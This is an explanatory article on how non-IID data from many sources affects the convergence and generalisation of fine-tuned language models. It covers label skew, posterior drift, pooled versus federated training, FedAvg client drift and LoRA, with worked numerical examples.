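# Non-IID data in language-model fine-tuning: effects on convergence and generalisation

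## What the IID assumption says and how text from many sources breaks it

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. They are non-IID when examples depend on one another or come from different distributions. This matters for language models because people who fine-tune them usually gather text from many users, annotators, websites or companies, then train as if it all came from one source.

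Such adaptation is usually called fine-tuning. A developer takes a pre-trained model, which has learned much about language by predicting words across a very large general collection of text, and continues training it on a smaller set of examples of the task. Each example pairs an input x with the desired output y.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data. In one of them, the task is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review, so x is the text, y is the rating from 1 to 5, and a tag identifies the reviewer. The training set holds 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people. The source here is the reviewer, but a source is whatever groups the examples, so in other datasets it may be an annotator, a product category, a platform, a language or a company. The same description fits models that generate text. In the *WILDS*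 code-completion dataset, x is a stretch of Python code, y is the next token (a word or piece of one), and the source is the GitHub repository that the code belongs to.

### Empirical risk and the two halves of IID

Fine-tuning is a case of empirical risk minimisation. A loss function puts a number on the error of each prediction, and the risk of a predictor f is its average loss over the whole population:

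R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this average, because nobody knows the population's distribution. Developers compute the empirical risk instead, which is the average over the n examples they have:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

They then adjust the model's weights to make R̂ small. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, picks a random example or small batch, uses the gradient to find which change in the weights would lower the loss on that data, and takes a small step in that direction.

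The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) builds on an identity that looks trivial:

R(f) = R̂(f) + [R(f) − R̂(f)]

Optimisation reduces R̂(f). The bracketed term is the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training examples and on fresh ones. Results about optimisation mostly hold whatever process produced the data, but any claim about the gap needs an assumption about that process, commonly IID. If the predictor is fixed in advance, the examples are IID and the losses are bounded, then R̂(f) is an average of n independent terms with mean R(f), so it approaches R(f) as n grows. A predictor chosen using those same examples needs further argument, which usually starts from the same fact.

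von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, list the two halves of IID as separate assumptions. Independence means that one example carries no information about another beyond what the distribution already gives. It fails in drug discovery, for instance, where chemists hand-pick the compounds they test. Identical distribution means that the distribution stays fixed, from the first example to the last and on into use. Time series break this condition, and so does any model that meets different data after training. Their example of safely independent data is a collection of handwritten digits by many different people. That seems right if each person contributes a digit or two, and much less so if each contributes two hundred. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concedes in a footnote that independence typically fails in practice.

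### Five ways the reviews depart from IID

Under covariate shift, sources differ in which texts occur, but the same text would get the same label from any source. For example, one reviewer in the dataset writes about shoes and another about an accessory for a trail camera. If Pₖ is the distribution of reviewer k's texts x and star ratings y, then Pₖ(x) varies with k while Pₖ(y | x) does not. A single rule for predicting stars from text could still work for every reviewer. The practical difficulty is that the model sees few examples of some kinds of text.

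With label skew, sources differ in how often each label occurs. Some reviewers give nearly everything five stars and others spread their ratings out, so the label distribution Pₖ(y) varies between reviewers.

Posterior drift occurs when the same text gets different labels in different sources, so that Pₖ(y | x) itself varies. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) discusses it alongside covariate shift and treats it as a model of noisy labelling by human annotators. The Amazon reviews suggest such drift, since one reviewer gives five stars to shoes whose colour fades very quickly, while another gives four to a product that works well apart from a slight tilt. These reviews can't establish it by themselves because their texts differ. Labels from several people for the same text are better evidence. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization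 Under Posterior Drift*, cite the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life", which two of five annotators marked very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A model that sees only the sentence cannot agree with all five, and theory can put a lower bound on the resulting loss.

Label skew can itself produce posterior drift. Suppose a lukewarm phrase appears in 1% of everyone's five-star reviews and 3% of everyone's four-star reviews. Anna gives five stars 80% of the time and four stars otherwise, while Ben splits evenly between the two. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the phrase comes with five stars is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.006), or 57%, for Anna, and 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.015), or 25%, for Ben. The best guess for the same words is therefore five stars for her and four for him, although they use the phrase in the same way. Label skew leaves the best guess unchanged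 only where the text leaves little doubt about the rating.

Sources also supply unequal amounts of data. After Koh and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 150 reviews in the filtered data, the 1,252 training reviewers had at least 75 reviews each and 196 on average. The formula for R̂ counts every review equally, so someone with 1,500 reviews has twenty times the weight of someone with 75. Zhu and colleagues instead average within each reviewer first and then across reviewers, which gives each reviewer equal weight in the pooled objective. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*, point out that the effect of unequal amounts depends on whether the sources also differ in distribution. If all reviewers wrote and rated alike, it would hardly matter whose reviews filled the dataset.

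The remaining departure from IID is dependence among texts by one writer. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, describes such data as sampled in two steps, first drawing a person and then drawing an example from that person's distribution. Which half of IID fails depends partly on whether we treat the reviewers as fixed or random. If they are fixed, their reviews are independent draws from different distributions. If they are random draws, every review has the same distribution, the mixture over all people, but two reviews by one person are correlated.

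The dependence has a price that one can write down. Take N reviewers with m reviews each, and a predictor fixed in advance. The variance of its measured average loss is

between / N + within / (N × m)

where "between" is the variance of the average loss from person to person and "within" is the variance among one person's reviews. More reviews per person shrink only the "within" part. For learning how people differ, the dataset has a sample size of 1,252, however many thousands of reviews it contains. Shuffling does not change this. It removes only the dependence that comes from order, such as reviews stored by date.

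Papers use different names for the same shifts. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) uses "statistical heterogeneity" for all differences between different owners' data, and its terms for specific kinds of difference only partly match those in the other two surveys.

| Term | What varies between sources | *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* | *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* | Jimenez and colleagues |
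|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | feature distribution skew | feature distribution skew | marginal attribute skew |
| Label skew | P(y) | label distribution skew | label distribution skew | marginal label skew |
| Posterior drift | P(y given x) | concept shift | label preference skew | conditional label skew |

### Pooled data and data kept apart

What these departures do to training depends on where the data are. In pooled training, a developer mixes the examples of all sources, shuffles them and fits one model that gets no information about the source. If each step picks an example at random from the pool, the expected gradient is

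Σₖ (nₖ/n) ∇R̂ₖ

where nₖ is the number of reviews by reviewer k and R̂ₖ is the average loss on them. That is exactly the gradient of the empirical risk on the whole mixture. In statistical terms it is unbiased, and the optimiser has no more trouble than it would have with any other dataset of similar difficulty.

The main risk with pooled data is therefore that the model generalises poorly, or that tests overestimate how well it generalises. The mixture of 1,252 reviewers may not represent the people who will use the model, and average accuracy can be good even when accuracy for some of them is poor. When Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, on the pooled reviews, its accuracy ranged from 12% to 100% across people absent from training. Each person had only 75 test reviews, so chance explains some of that spread, but not all of it. The usual random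 split can cause an overestimate because it puts reviews by the same people in both the training and test sets, so the score measures accuracy on new reviews by familiar people. A source-disjoint split puts all of a reviewer's reviews in one set, so its score measures accuracy on people absent from training.

Privacy, law or commercial secrecy sometimes prevents people from pooling data. Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and described unbalanced, non-IID data as a defining characteristic of the setting. In each round, a server sends the current model to a selection of data owners, called clients. Each client trains the model for some steps on its own data and sends back an update. The server averages the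 updates, usually weighting each client by its number of examples. This standard method is called FedAvg, short for federated averaging. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gave typical figures for phone applications of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds of training. The clients can also be a few hospitals or banks.

Sending a whole language model between clients and server in every round of federated fine-tuning takes a lot of bandwidth, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common way to avoid it. LoRA freezes each p × q weight matrix W that it adapts and learns a correction BA, where B is p × r and A is r × q. The rank r is small, typically 1, 2, 4 or 8 according to *CLLoRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One of the two matrices starts with random values and the other with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from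 the pre-trained model. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 1/256 as many, and clients send only these. Developers also use LoRA on pooled data, mainly to save memory. With non-IID clients, LoRA may reduce quality. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that federated LoRA can do substantially worse than federated training of all the weights.

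Keeping the data apart adds a convergence problem. Each client's local steps follow the gradient of its own R̂ₖ rather than that of the mixture, so the clients' models move towards different optima between averaging rounds, which is known as client drift. If every client took a single step from the same weights and the server averaged the results, weighted by each client's amount of data, the update would match a pooled step. The match fails when clients take many steps to save communication, or when only some of them take part. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) described how clients' weights then move away, quickly and cumulatively, from the weights that central training would reach. This remains a concern in *CF-LoRA* (2026), which starts from the observation that non-IID clients can slow FedAvg's convergence and impair its generalisation.

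Federated training, like pooled training, can produce a model that fails on people who contributed no training data. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) distinguishes cross-client shift, where differences among participating clients hinder training, from out-client shift, where participants differ from others who later use the model. A federated rating model could converge well and still fail on new reviewers.

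### Differences in data and differences in machines

"Heterogeneity" in this literature can also mean differences in clients' hardware. A phone with little memory can train only a low-rank LoRA correction, while a company's server can train a higher-rank one. The central server then receives matrices of different sizes and cannot average them directly. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) addresses this problem, which would arise even if every client held IID data. A method that handles unequal ranks may do nothing about reviewers who rate differently, so a claim to handle "heterogeneous clients" may refer to only one of these problems.

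In federated learning, the conditions a phone must meet to take part in training affect whose data the model learns from. Phones usually qualify when they are charging, idle and on free wi-fi, which mostly means at night. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that the mix of regions in training therefore changes over the day, because local time depends on longitude. If training needs more memory than running the model does, people with cheap phones also get a model trained on data from people with expensive ones.

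### Kinds of evidence

Theory can prove that non-IID data must cause a loss or a slowdown under stated conditions, and can identify which quantities control it, but it rarely gives the size of the effect for a particular model and dataset. Tests on unseen sources measure the actual drop in performance. They are weaker evidence about causes, because when a model predicts a reviewer's ratings poorly, the reviewer may have unusual standards or may just write reviews that reveal little about the rating.

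Controlled training experiments can isolate a cause by holding the model and the examples fixed and changing only how the examples are grouped, or whether the model is given their source. However, the data are often artificial. Many federated experiments divide one ordinary dataset among simulated clients so that each gets a different mix of labels. Jimenez and colleagues found label skew to be the most studied type by some margin, but this is weak evidence of how common it is outside the laboratory. Data from real users, such as preference ratings or text typed on phones, contain the mixture of shifts that occurs in practice, but usually have no IID version to compare with.

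## Theory: what one model fitted to pooled data can lose

If sources label the same text differently, a pooled model must be wrong for some of them, and neither more data nor a larger network will help. Zhu and colleagues calculate the size of this unavoidable error by comparing the lowest error rates a model could reach with no, partial and full information about the source.

### The lowest possible error with and without the source

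In Zhu and colleagues' setting, a source D is drawn at random, and then a text X and its label Y are drawn from that source's distribution. The developer may also have some information M about the source, such as an annotator's age and home region, or a reviewer's other reviews without their star ratings. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, had already studied predictors that use this second kind of information, receiving unlabelled examples from the new source together with the item to classify. Zhu and colleagues assume that M does not help predict labels once the source is fully known. If we know exactly how Anna rates, for example, her age does not help us predict her next rating.

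A model that sees only the text does best by choosing the label that is most common for that text across all sources. Its error rate is then

R_pool = 1 − E[maxₖ P(Y = k | X)]

where k runs over the labels and E averages over texts. A model that also sees M can choose the most common label among sources with that M, and a model that knows D can choose the most common label for that one source:

R_info = 1 − E[maxₖ P(Y = k | X, M)]

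R_full = 1 − E[maxₖ P(Y = k | X, D)]

The order is always R_pool ≥ R_info ≥ R_full. A model that receives M can ignore it, so its best error rate cannot be higher than that of a model without M. A model that knows D loses nothing by lacking M, so its best error rate cannot be higher than that of a model that receives M but not D. Nobody knows D, in the sense required here, for a reviewer who arrives after training, so R_full is a lower bound on the error rate any method could achieve for that reviewer.

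### The price of ignoring the source

Theorem 1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the loss from ignoring the source, R_pool − R_info. It uses the margin γ(X, M), which is the probability of the most likely label minus the probability of the second most likely, given the text and the information about the source. If 90% of such sources call a text positive and 10% negative, the margin is 0.8. Write f_pool(X) for the best label given the text alone and f_info(X, M) for the best label given both. Then

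E[γ(X, M) · 1{f_pool(X) ≠ f_info(X, M)}] ≤ R_pool − R_info ≤ P(f_pool(X) ≠ f_info(X, M))

where 1{…} equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. The proof goes case by case. If the two models choose the same label, they are wrong equally often. If they differ, the informed model has the most likely label and the pooled model has at best the second most likely. The informed model's advantage is then at least the margin and at most 1, and averaging over all cases gives both bounds.

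Suppose two groups of reviewers are equally common, and that for one text 90% of group A and 20% of group B would choose "positive". Across both groups 55% would choose "positive", so the pooled model predicts 55% for everyone.

| | Label the text positive | Pooled model's error | Informed model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | 15% |

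Ignoring the source lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on average. The entire drop comes from group B, the only group where the two models disagree. Group B makes up half of the cases and has a margin of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the lower bound is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the upper bound is 0.50. The lower bound is exact here, as it always is with two labels, because a pooled model that misses the most likely label must have chosen the second most likely. With five possible star ratings, the pooled model may choose the third or fourth most likely, and the true drop in accuracy then exceeds the lower bound.

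Theorem 2 turns this into a single number for problems with posterior drift. It needs two quantities. The first, γ, is a margin that every combination of text and source information must reach. The second, ε, is the probability that two independent draws of M for the same text lead to different best labels. Under these conditions

R_pool − R_info ≥ γ × ε / 2

In the example, γ is 0.6, the smaller of the two margins. Two random reviewers come from different groups half the time, so ε is 0.5 and the theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.15. This is half of the true loss because of the factor of 2 in the theorem. Suppose there are only two labels and a share q of sources has a best label other than the pooled one. Two random sources then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and half of this is q(1 − q), which is less than q. This value is 0.25 when q is 0.5, but 0.0475 when q is 0.05, which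 is nearly exact. The guarantee is therefore tightest when few sources have a best label that differs from the pooled one.

The requirement on γ is strict. A single review for which four and five stars are equally likely makes γ zero, and Theorem 2 then guarantees nothing. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it weights each case by its own margin.

When these margins are small, sources can disagree often while pooling adds little error. Suppose Anna and Ben, the two reviewers who use a lukewarm phrase in the same way but differ in how often they give five stars, write equally many reviews. About 38% of the reviews with that phrase carry five stars, so a pooled model predicts four stars for both reviewers and errs 38% of the time. A model that is told who the reviewer is errs 32% of the time. The two models disagree on all of Anna's uses of the phrase, which are 41% of the total, but her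 margin is only 14 points, so pooling adds only about 6 percentage points of error.

Partial information about which group a person belongs to can reduce error substantially or not at all. If the developer in the example of groups A and B has only a profile that identifies the right group 80% of the time, 76% of people with profile A choose "positive", and 34% of people with profile B do. A model given the profile is wrong 24% of the time for profile A and 34% for profile B, or 29% on average. This is about midway between the pooled model's 45% and the 15% possible with full knowledge of the groups. If the profile is right only 55% of the time, 51.5% of people with profile B choose "positive", so the best answer is "positive" for everyone and the profile doesn't reduce error, even though it carries some information. In this example, the profile must be right more than 57% of the time to help.

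Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result, Theorem 3, for the distance between partial and full information. It has the same form as Theorem 1, with the margin for the individual source in place of γ(X, M). With the 80% profile, the lower bound is again exact, at 14 points. A more basic obstacle is that developers need M for every source in the training data, and *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that old datasets often predate such records.

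### When one classifier is best for every source

In the opposite case, f_pool, f_info and the best classifier for each source all give the same answer for every text. Zhu and colleagues call this the universal Bayes classifier condition, after the Bayes classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error. Because f_pool and f_info never disagree, Theorem 1 then gives R_pool = R_info.

The condition holds under covariate shift alone. It also holds when sources follow different rules but their texts never overlap. If the sources are Finnish and English reviews, a pooled model can apply one rule to Finnish and another to English, since the text reveals the source. Posterior drift harms a pooled model only to the extent that the model cannot infer from the text which source's rule applies.

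Source information may still help a small model under this condition. In one of their examples, each item is a number x. In one source, x lies between 0 and 2 and the label changes from negative to positive at 1. In the other, x lies between 4 and 6 and the label makes the same change at 5. A rule that uses only x can classify every item correctly, but its predicted label must change three times as x increases. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so the best one misclassifies half of the rarer source. If that source supplies 40% of the items, the error is 20%. A linear classifier that also receives the source can use a threshold of 1 for the first source and 5 for the second, and make no errors.

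Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of gain disappears as models grow, assuming that the source-aware models can reproduce any pooled model by ignoring M and that the pooled models become flexible enough to approximate any classifier. The lowest errors the two kinds of model can reach then converge to the same limit. Consistent with this, adding a description of the picture's style in their image tests raised accuracy by 1.4 points with a small version of the image model DINOv2, but by only about a quarter of a point with a large one.

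The condition helps to explain a result that has puzzled researchers since 2020. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared pooled training with methods designed for unseen sources on seven image datasets, and found that none of them beat carefully tuned pooled training by more than 1%. In 2025, a better-tuned version of pooled training outperformed all recent specialised methods on the same datasets. The sources in these datasets are mostly visual styles, such as photographs and sketches, and the correct label for an object is the same in each. One classifier can therefore be right for every style, and knowing the style adds little.

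A further reason, which applies even where sources disagree, is that most of the specialised methods use source labels during training but predict from the input alone. R_pool is the lowest average error any such predictor can reach, however it is trained. These methods can make better use of limited data or protect the worst-served sources, but they cannot recover the 30 points lost in the example of groups A and B. A benchmark that compares only these methods therefore does not test whether source information is valuable.

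### Why the number of sources matters

*What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) separates two gaps in the loss of a model trained on a sample of sources. The out-of-sample gap is the difference between the model's loss on its training examples and its loss on fresh examples from the same sources. The participation gap is the further difference between its loss on those fresh examples and its loss on examples from sources absent from training. Although the paper is about federated learning, its definitions apply equally to pooled data. The participation gap is zero if all sources have the same distribution. Otherwise, collecting more examples from each source can close the out-of-sample gap and leave the participation gap open. According to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), most theoretical work on federated generalisation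 has focused on the out-of-sample gap.

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, give a rate for pooled training. With N sources and m examples from each, and for typical classes of model, the average error on new sources exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most an amount of order

1/√(N × m) + 1/√N

The first term depends on the total number of examples and the second only on the number of sources. For the 1,252 Amazon reviewers, with 196 reviews each on average, the terms are 0.002 and 0.028. The formula omits constants that depend on the model, so these values don't predict the error, but they show how each term responds to more data. Ten times as many reviews per person would cut the first term to 0.0006 and leave the second unchanged, while ten times as many reviewers would divide both by about three.

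Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, object that such bounds treat sources like ordinary data points and ignore how far apart they are. Their own bound also depends on how similar the sources are in the model's internal representation of the data. This seems relevant to fine-tuning, where the pre-trained model supplies most of that representation. But their analysis assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't cover cases where people disagree about the label.

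All of these results concern average error, which can be low even when error on some sources is very high. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give an example with two classifiers. The first errs on 30% of examples in every source. The second makes no errors on half of the sources and errs on 50% of examples in the rest, which is chance level with two labels. Pooled training selects the second classifier because its average error is lower, at 25%. They therefore analyse a different rule, which picks the classifier with the lowest error on its worst training source.

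They ask how many randomly drawn sources this rule needs before the chosen classifier has an error of at most τ on nearly every new source. Their only assumption about how the sources relate to one another is that some classifier available to the learner has an error at least α below τ on all of them.

The answer depends on the size of the largest shattered set of sources, which they call the domain shattering dimension, d. A set is shattered if, however it is divided into two groups, some available classifier has an error below τ − α on every source in the first group and above τ on every source in the second. Good results on some sources in a shattered set are therefore no evidence about the others. If each classifier has about the same error on every source, d is 1 and a single source can be enough.

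With N training sources, the share of new sources on which the error exceeds τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

(d log²N + log(1/δ)) / N

They also prove that no method can in general do better than order (d + log(1/δ)) / N, so the two results nearly match. For the lower bound, they construct d rare sources, each with two possible versions, such that no classifier does well on both. A learner that has never seen a rare source cannot tell which version is real, so it will fail on many of the sources it missed. The lower bound uses a slightly stricter error threshold and may require adding a few artificial sources, so it shows that some collections of sources are this hard, but not that Amazon reviewers are.

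If d stays fixed, halving the share of badly served sources takes roughly twice as many sources. Calculating how many reviewers are needed would require d, which is generally hard to compute. Dwork and colleagues show that d is at most of order VC × log(1/α), where VC is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For a neural network with millions of weights, this bound is far too high to be useful.

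*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) reduces the total number of labels needed, though the number of sources that the developer must observe still grows with d. Its 2025 predecessor needed a total that grew in proportion to N × VC. If the developer lets a classifier fail on a small share of the training sources, say 1%, a total of order VC is enough, whatever the number of sources. The share of badly served new sources may then rise by about the same 1%. The paper also shows that labelled examples from the new source don't reduce the worst-case requirement until there are enough of them to learn from on their own.

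### What the theorems leave out

Comparing R_pool with R_info means comparing ideal predictors, which could be found only with unlimited data. Information about the source can never hurt an ideal predictor, but it can hurt a model trained on limited data, because a model that treats sources differently has fewer examples from which to learn each source's patterns.

In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) calculate this trade-off for the extreme case of a separate model for each source. Let V be the average squared distance between each source's best weights and the average of those weights. If N sources hold m examples each, the excess error is at most of order 1/(N × m) + V for one shared model and 1/m for separate models. Up to a constant factor, the shared model is as good as any method when V is below about 1/m, and separate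 models are as good as any method when V is above it. The threshold falls as m grows, so differences between sources that were too small to matter with 20 examples each may justify separate training with 2,000. The proof assumes smooth, strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point. Neural-network losses are not strongly convex, so for language models the result indicates the direction of the effect but does not give the threshold.

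With limited data, pooling can also be inefficient when one classifier is best for every source, because some sources may have much noisier labels than others. A developer who knew which sources were clean could rely on those. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, show that plain pooling is good enough if enough of the sources are good, for instance half of them when all are the same size, but not in general. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that no algorithm using the data alone can always match a developer who knows which sources are clean, however many examples each source supplies. Their proof needs a number of sources that grows exponentially with the number of examples in each. At 196 reviews per person, that is far more reviewers than any dataset could hold, so the theorem gives little reason to expect trouble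 with product reviews.

The theorems of Zhu and colleagues concern the number of wrong labels, whereas fine-tuning usually minimises the log loss, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Ignoring the source of the data can increase the log loss without causing more errors. Suppose that 90% of one group and 60% of another, equally large group call a text positive. "Positive" is the best answer for both groups, so a model that ignores the group makes no extra errors. But a model fitted to the pooled data would assign 75% to "positive" for everyone, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Its average log loss is 0.81 bits, against 0.72 for a model that is given the group. This difference matters wherever people use the probabilities themselves, such as when they generate text by sampling from a model.

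These theorems also don't cover optimisation. They describe the best predictor of each type, but not whether training would find it. This matters fairly little for pooled data, but client drift can leave a federated model worse than the best pooled one, even if all clients label each input the same way.

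## Theory: how differences between sources slow or bias training

The gap between one source's gradient and the average gradient adds noise to each step of pooled training. In federated training, it can also change the weights to which training converges.

### Noise and conflict in pooled data

After shuffling, each step of pooled training follows the mixture's gradient on average, but any single example comes from one source. The variance of a one-example gradient is

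within + Σₖ (nₖ/n) ‖∇R̂ₖ − ∇R̂‖²

where "within" is the average variance among gradients from the same source and ∇R̂ is the gradient for the whole mixture. A random batch of b examples divides the whole sum by b. If every batch contains the sources in their overall proportions, the second term disappears, which is easy to arrange with seven datasets and impossible with 1,252 reviewers and a batch of 32. Pooled training therefore pays for differences between sources in extra steps or larger batches.

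Two sources' gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, which means a small gradient step on one source raises the loss on the other. At the pooled optimum, some conflict is unavoidable unless every source is also at its own optimum, because the sources' gradients, weighted by source size, sum to zero.

*Which and When to Admit* (2026) argues that LoRA makes this worse, because a low-rank correction cannot absorb conflicting gradients from individual examples. Its evidence comes from about 21,000 examples in seven datasets, covering reasoning, question answering, summarisation, dialogue and code. The mixture was deliberately varied to make conflict visible, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in an ordinary dataset. Topic is also a poor guide to which examples conflict. *GradientSpace* (2025) found little correlation between two examples' similarity in meaning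 and the similarity of their gradients, so it groups examples by gradient.

Developers can handle conflicting gradients in the optimiser, by projecting or reweighting them, or by choosing which examples go in each batch, as *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) does. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that putting contradictory examples in separate batches raised the accuracy of Qwen-7B from 82.3% to 85.1%. The variance formula does not predict this gain, since opposing examples in the same batch cancel some of each other's noise. The gain may depend on how the test treats contradictory answers, a problem that also affects experiments on data order.

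### Training on one source after another

Without shuffling, the gradient at each step is a biased estimate of the mixture's gradient, and the most recent source has the most influence. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems written under two incompatible conventions, A and B, with 864 examples of each. Every run used the same examples for 324 steps, and only their order changed. Chen then measured the share of the model's correct answers that followed convention B.

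When training finished all of A before starting B, the share was 0.869. Nine other orders, which shuffled the sources or alternated between them in blocks of up to 54 steps, gave shares between 0.407 and 0.492. The total number of correct answers, counting either convention, varied by less than 10%. Order therefore mainly affected which convention the model adopted and had little effect on how many problems it could solve. On a benchmark that accepts only one convention, the same change would look like a large gain or loss in ability, which is one possible explanation of the separate-batches result.

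These runs used a learning rate that falls to zero along a cosine curve. When Chen kept the learning rate constant, the share ranged over 0.22 across eight of the mixed orders, compared with 0.04 under the falling rate, and longer blocks had a larger effect. Chen proves an approximate bound in which the effect of order on the final weights is at most proportional to the length of one cycle through the sources times the greatest influence that any single moment of training has on the outcome. This explains the difference, because a falling learning rate makes the last steps small, so no block can dominate. A falling rate helps little when training visits each source only once, because the cycle is then as long as the whole run.

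The proportions of the data matter regardless of order. Doubling the amount of A relative to B moved the share from 0.453 to 0.312, close to the 0.333 that the mixture predicts. Adding a marker to the prompt identifying the convention removed almost all of the effect of order, as expected if posterior drift is the cause and the marker indicates which rule applies. The effects of the marker and of training on one source last also appeared in a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but that model's insensitivity to block length under a falling learning rate did not meet Chen's preset criterion.

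Sequential training also weakens the model's fit to earlier data even when the data was not designed to contain contradictions. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares ordered and shuffled fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions to coding problems. Both runs fitted the current batch equally well. On earlier batches, the shuffled run kept improving, while the ordered run's loss levelled off and then slowly rose. A developer with pooled data can avoid this by shuffling. Federated training on phones cannot, because the regions taking part change with the time of day.

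### FedAvg and a two-client example

Each participating client k starts a round of FedAvg from the server's weights w and takes K local steps. Each step changes the client's weights wₖ to wₖ − η∇R̂ₖ(wₖ), where η is the learning rate, usually with a random batch in place of all the client's data. The server then replaces w with the average Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ. From the second local step onwards, the clients compute their gradients at different weights, so the average no longer matches a pooled step.

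A model with a single weight w is enough to show how differences between data sources affect training. Suppose two clients hold equal amounts of data, and each has a loss of the form (a/2)(w − b)². Here b is the client's own best weight, and a is the curvature, which sets how fast the loss rises as w moves away from b. Client 1 has a = 1 and b = 0, and client 2 has a = 4 and b = 1. The average loss is lowest where the two gradients cancel, w + 4(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = 0.8. This is nearer to client 2's optimum because client 2's loss has the higher curvature.

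With a learning rate of 0.1, each local step multiplies client 1's distance from its optimum by 0.9 and client 2's by 0.6. Training starts at the pooled optimum, 0.8, and each client takes ten local steps per round. In the first round, client 1 moves to 0.279 and client 2 to 0.999, so the server's average is 0.639. The server's average falls to 0.610 in the second round and converges to 0.604. The average loss there is 0.248, compared with 0.200 at the pooled optimum.

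Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, give a formula for the point where FedAvg settles on losses of this kind. For one weight it is

w∞ = Σₖ Cₖbₖ / Σₖ Cₖ, with Cₖ = 1 − (1 − ηaₖ)^K

Cₖ is the fraction of the distance to its own optimum that client k covers in one round. The pooled optimum has the same form as the server's average, with the curvature aₖ in place of Cₖ. When the steps are few and small, Cₖ is nearly proportional to aₖ, so the server's average nearly matches the pooled optimum. After many steps, both clients have almost reached their own optima, so both values of C approach 1 and the server's result approaches the plain average of those optima, 0 and 1.

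| Local steps per round | Curvatures | Pooled optimum | FedAvg settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.604 |
| Unlimited | 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the clients have equal curvatures, they still drift apart in every round, but their movements cancel in the average. Drift therefore biases the result only if the clients also approach their own optima at different speeds. *Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective* (2021) likewise uses two groups of clients whose curvatures differ by a factor of two to prove that FedAvg's bias can be unavoidable at a given learning rate.

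Taking several local steps per round introduces some bias but saves communication. With one step per round, the distance to the settling point shrinks by a quarter each round, so removing 99% of it takes 17 rounds. With ten steps, three rounds are enough, but training settles at 0.604. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 has the same effect on the settling point as making the curvatures ten times smaller, since only the product ηa matters. The bias nearly disappears, but training takes 19 rounds, so the ten local steps no longer save any communication.

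The small-curvature case may be the relevant one for fine-tuning, since pre-trained models tend to drift less. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026) divided 136 vision-and-language tasks along the directions in which their gradients conflicted most, fine-tuned a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on each part, and averaged the copies once. This amounts to FedAvg with a single very long round, the setting in which FedAvg would do worst in the two-client example. Yet the averaged model scored 57.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for joint training. The paper's explanation assumes that all the copies stay in one flat region of the loss, where averaging reduces variance.

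Differences between clients can also slow FedAvg without biasing it. In another of Patel and colleagues' examples, the model has two weights, and each of the two clients has a loss that depends on a different one. One pair of weights is therefore best for both clients. But if each client fully optimises its own weight and leaves the other alone, averaging halves both changes, so each round removes only half of the remaining error. If the server doubled the averaged change, training would finish in one round.

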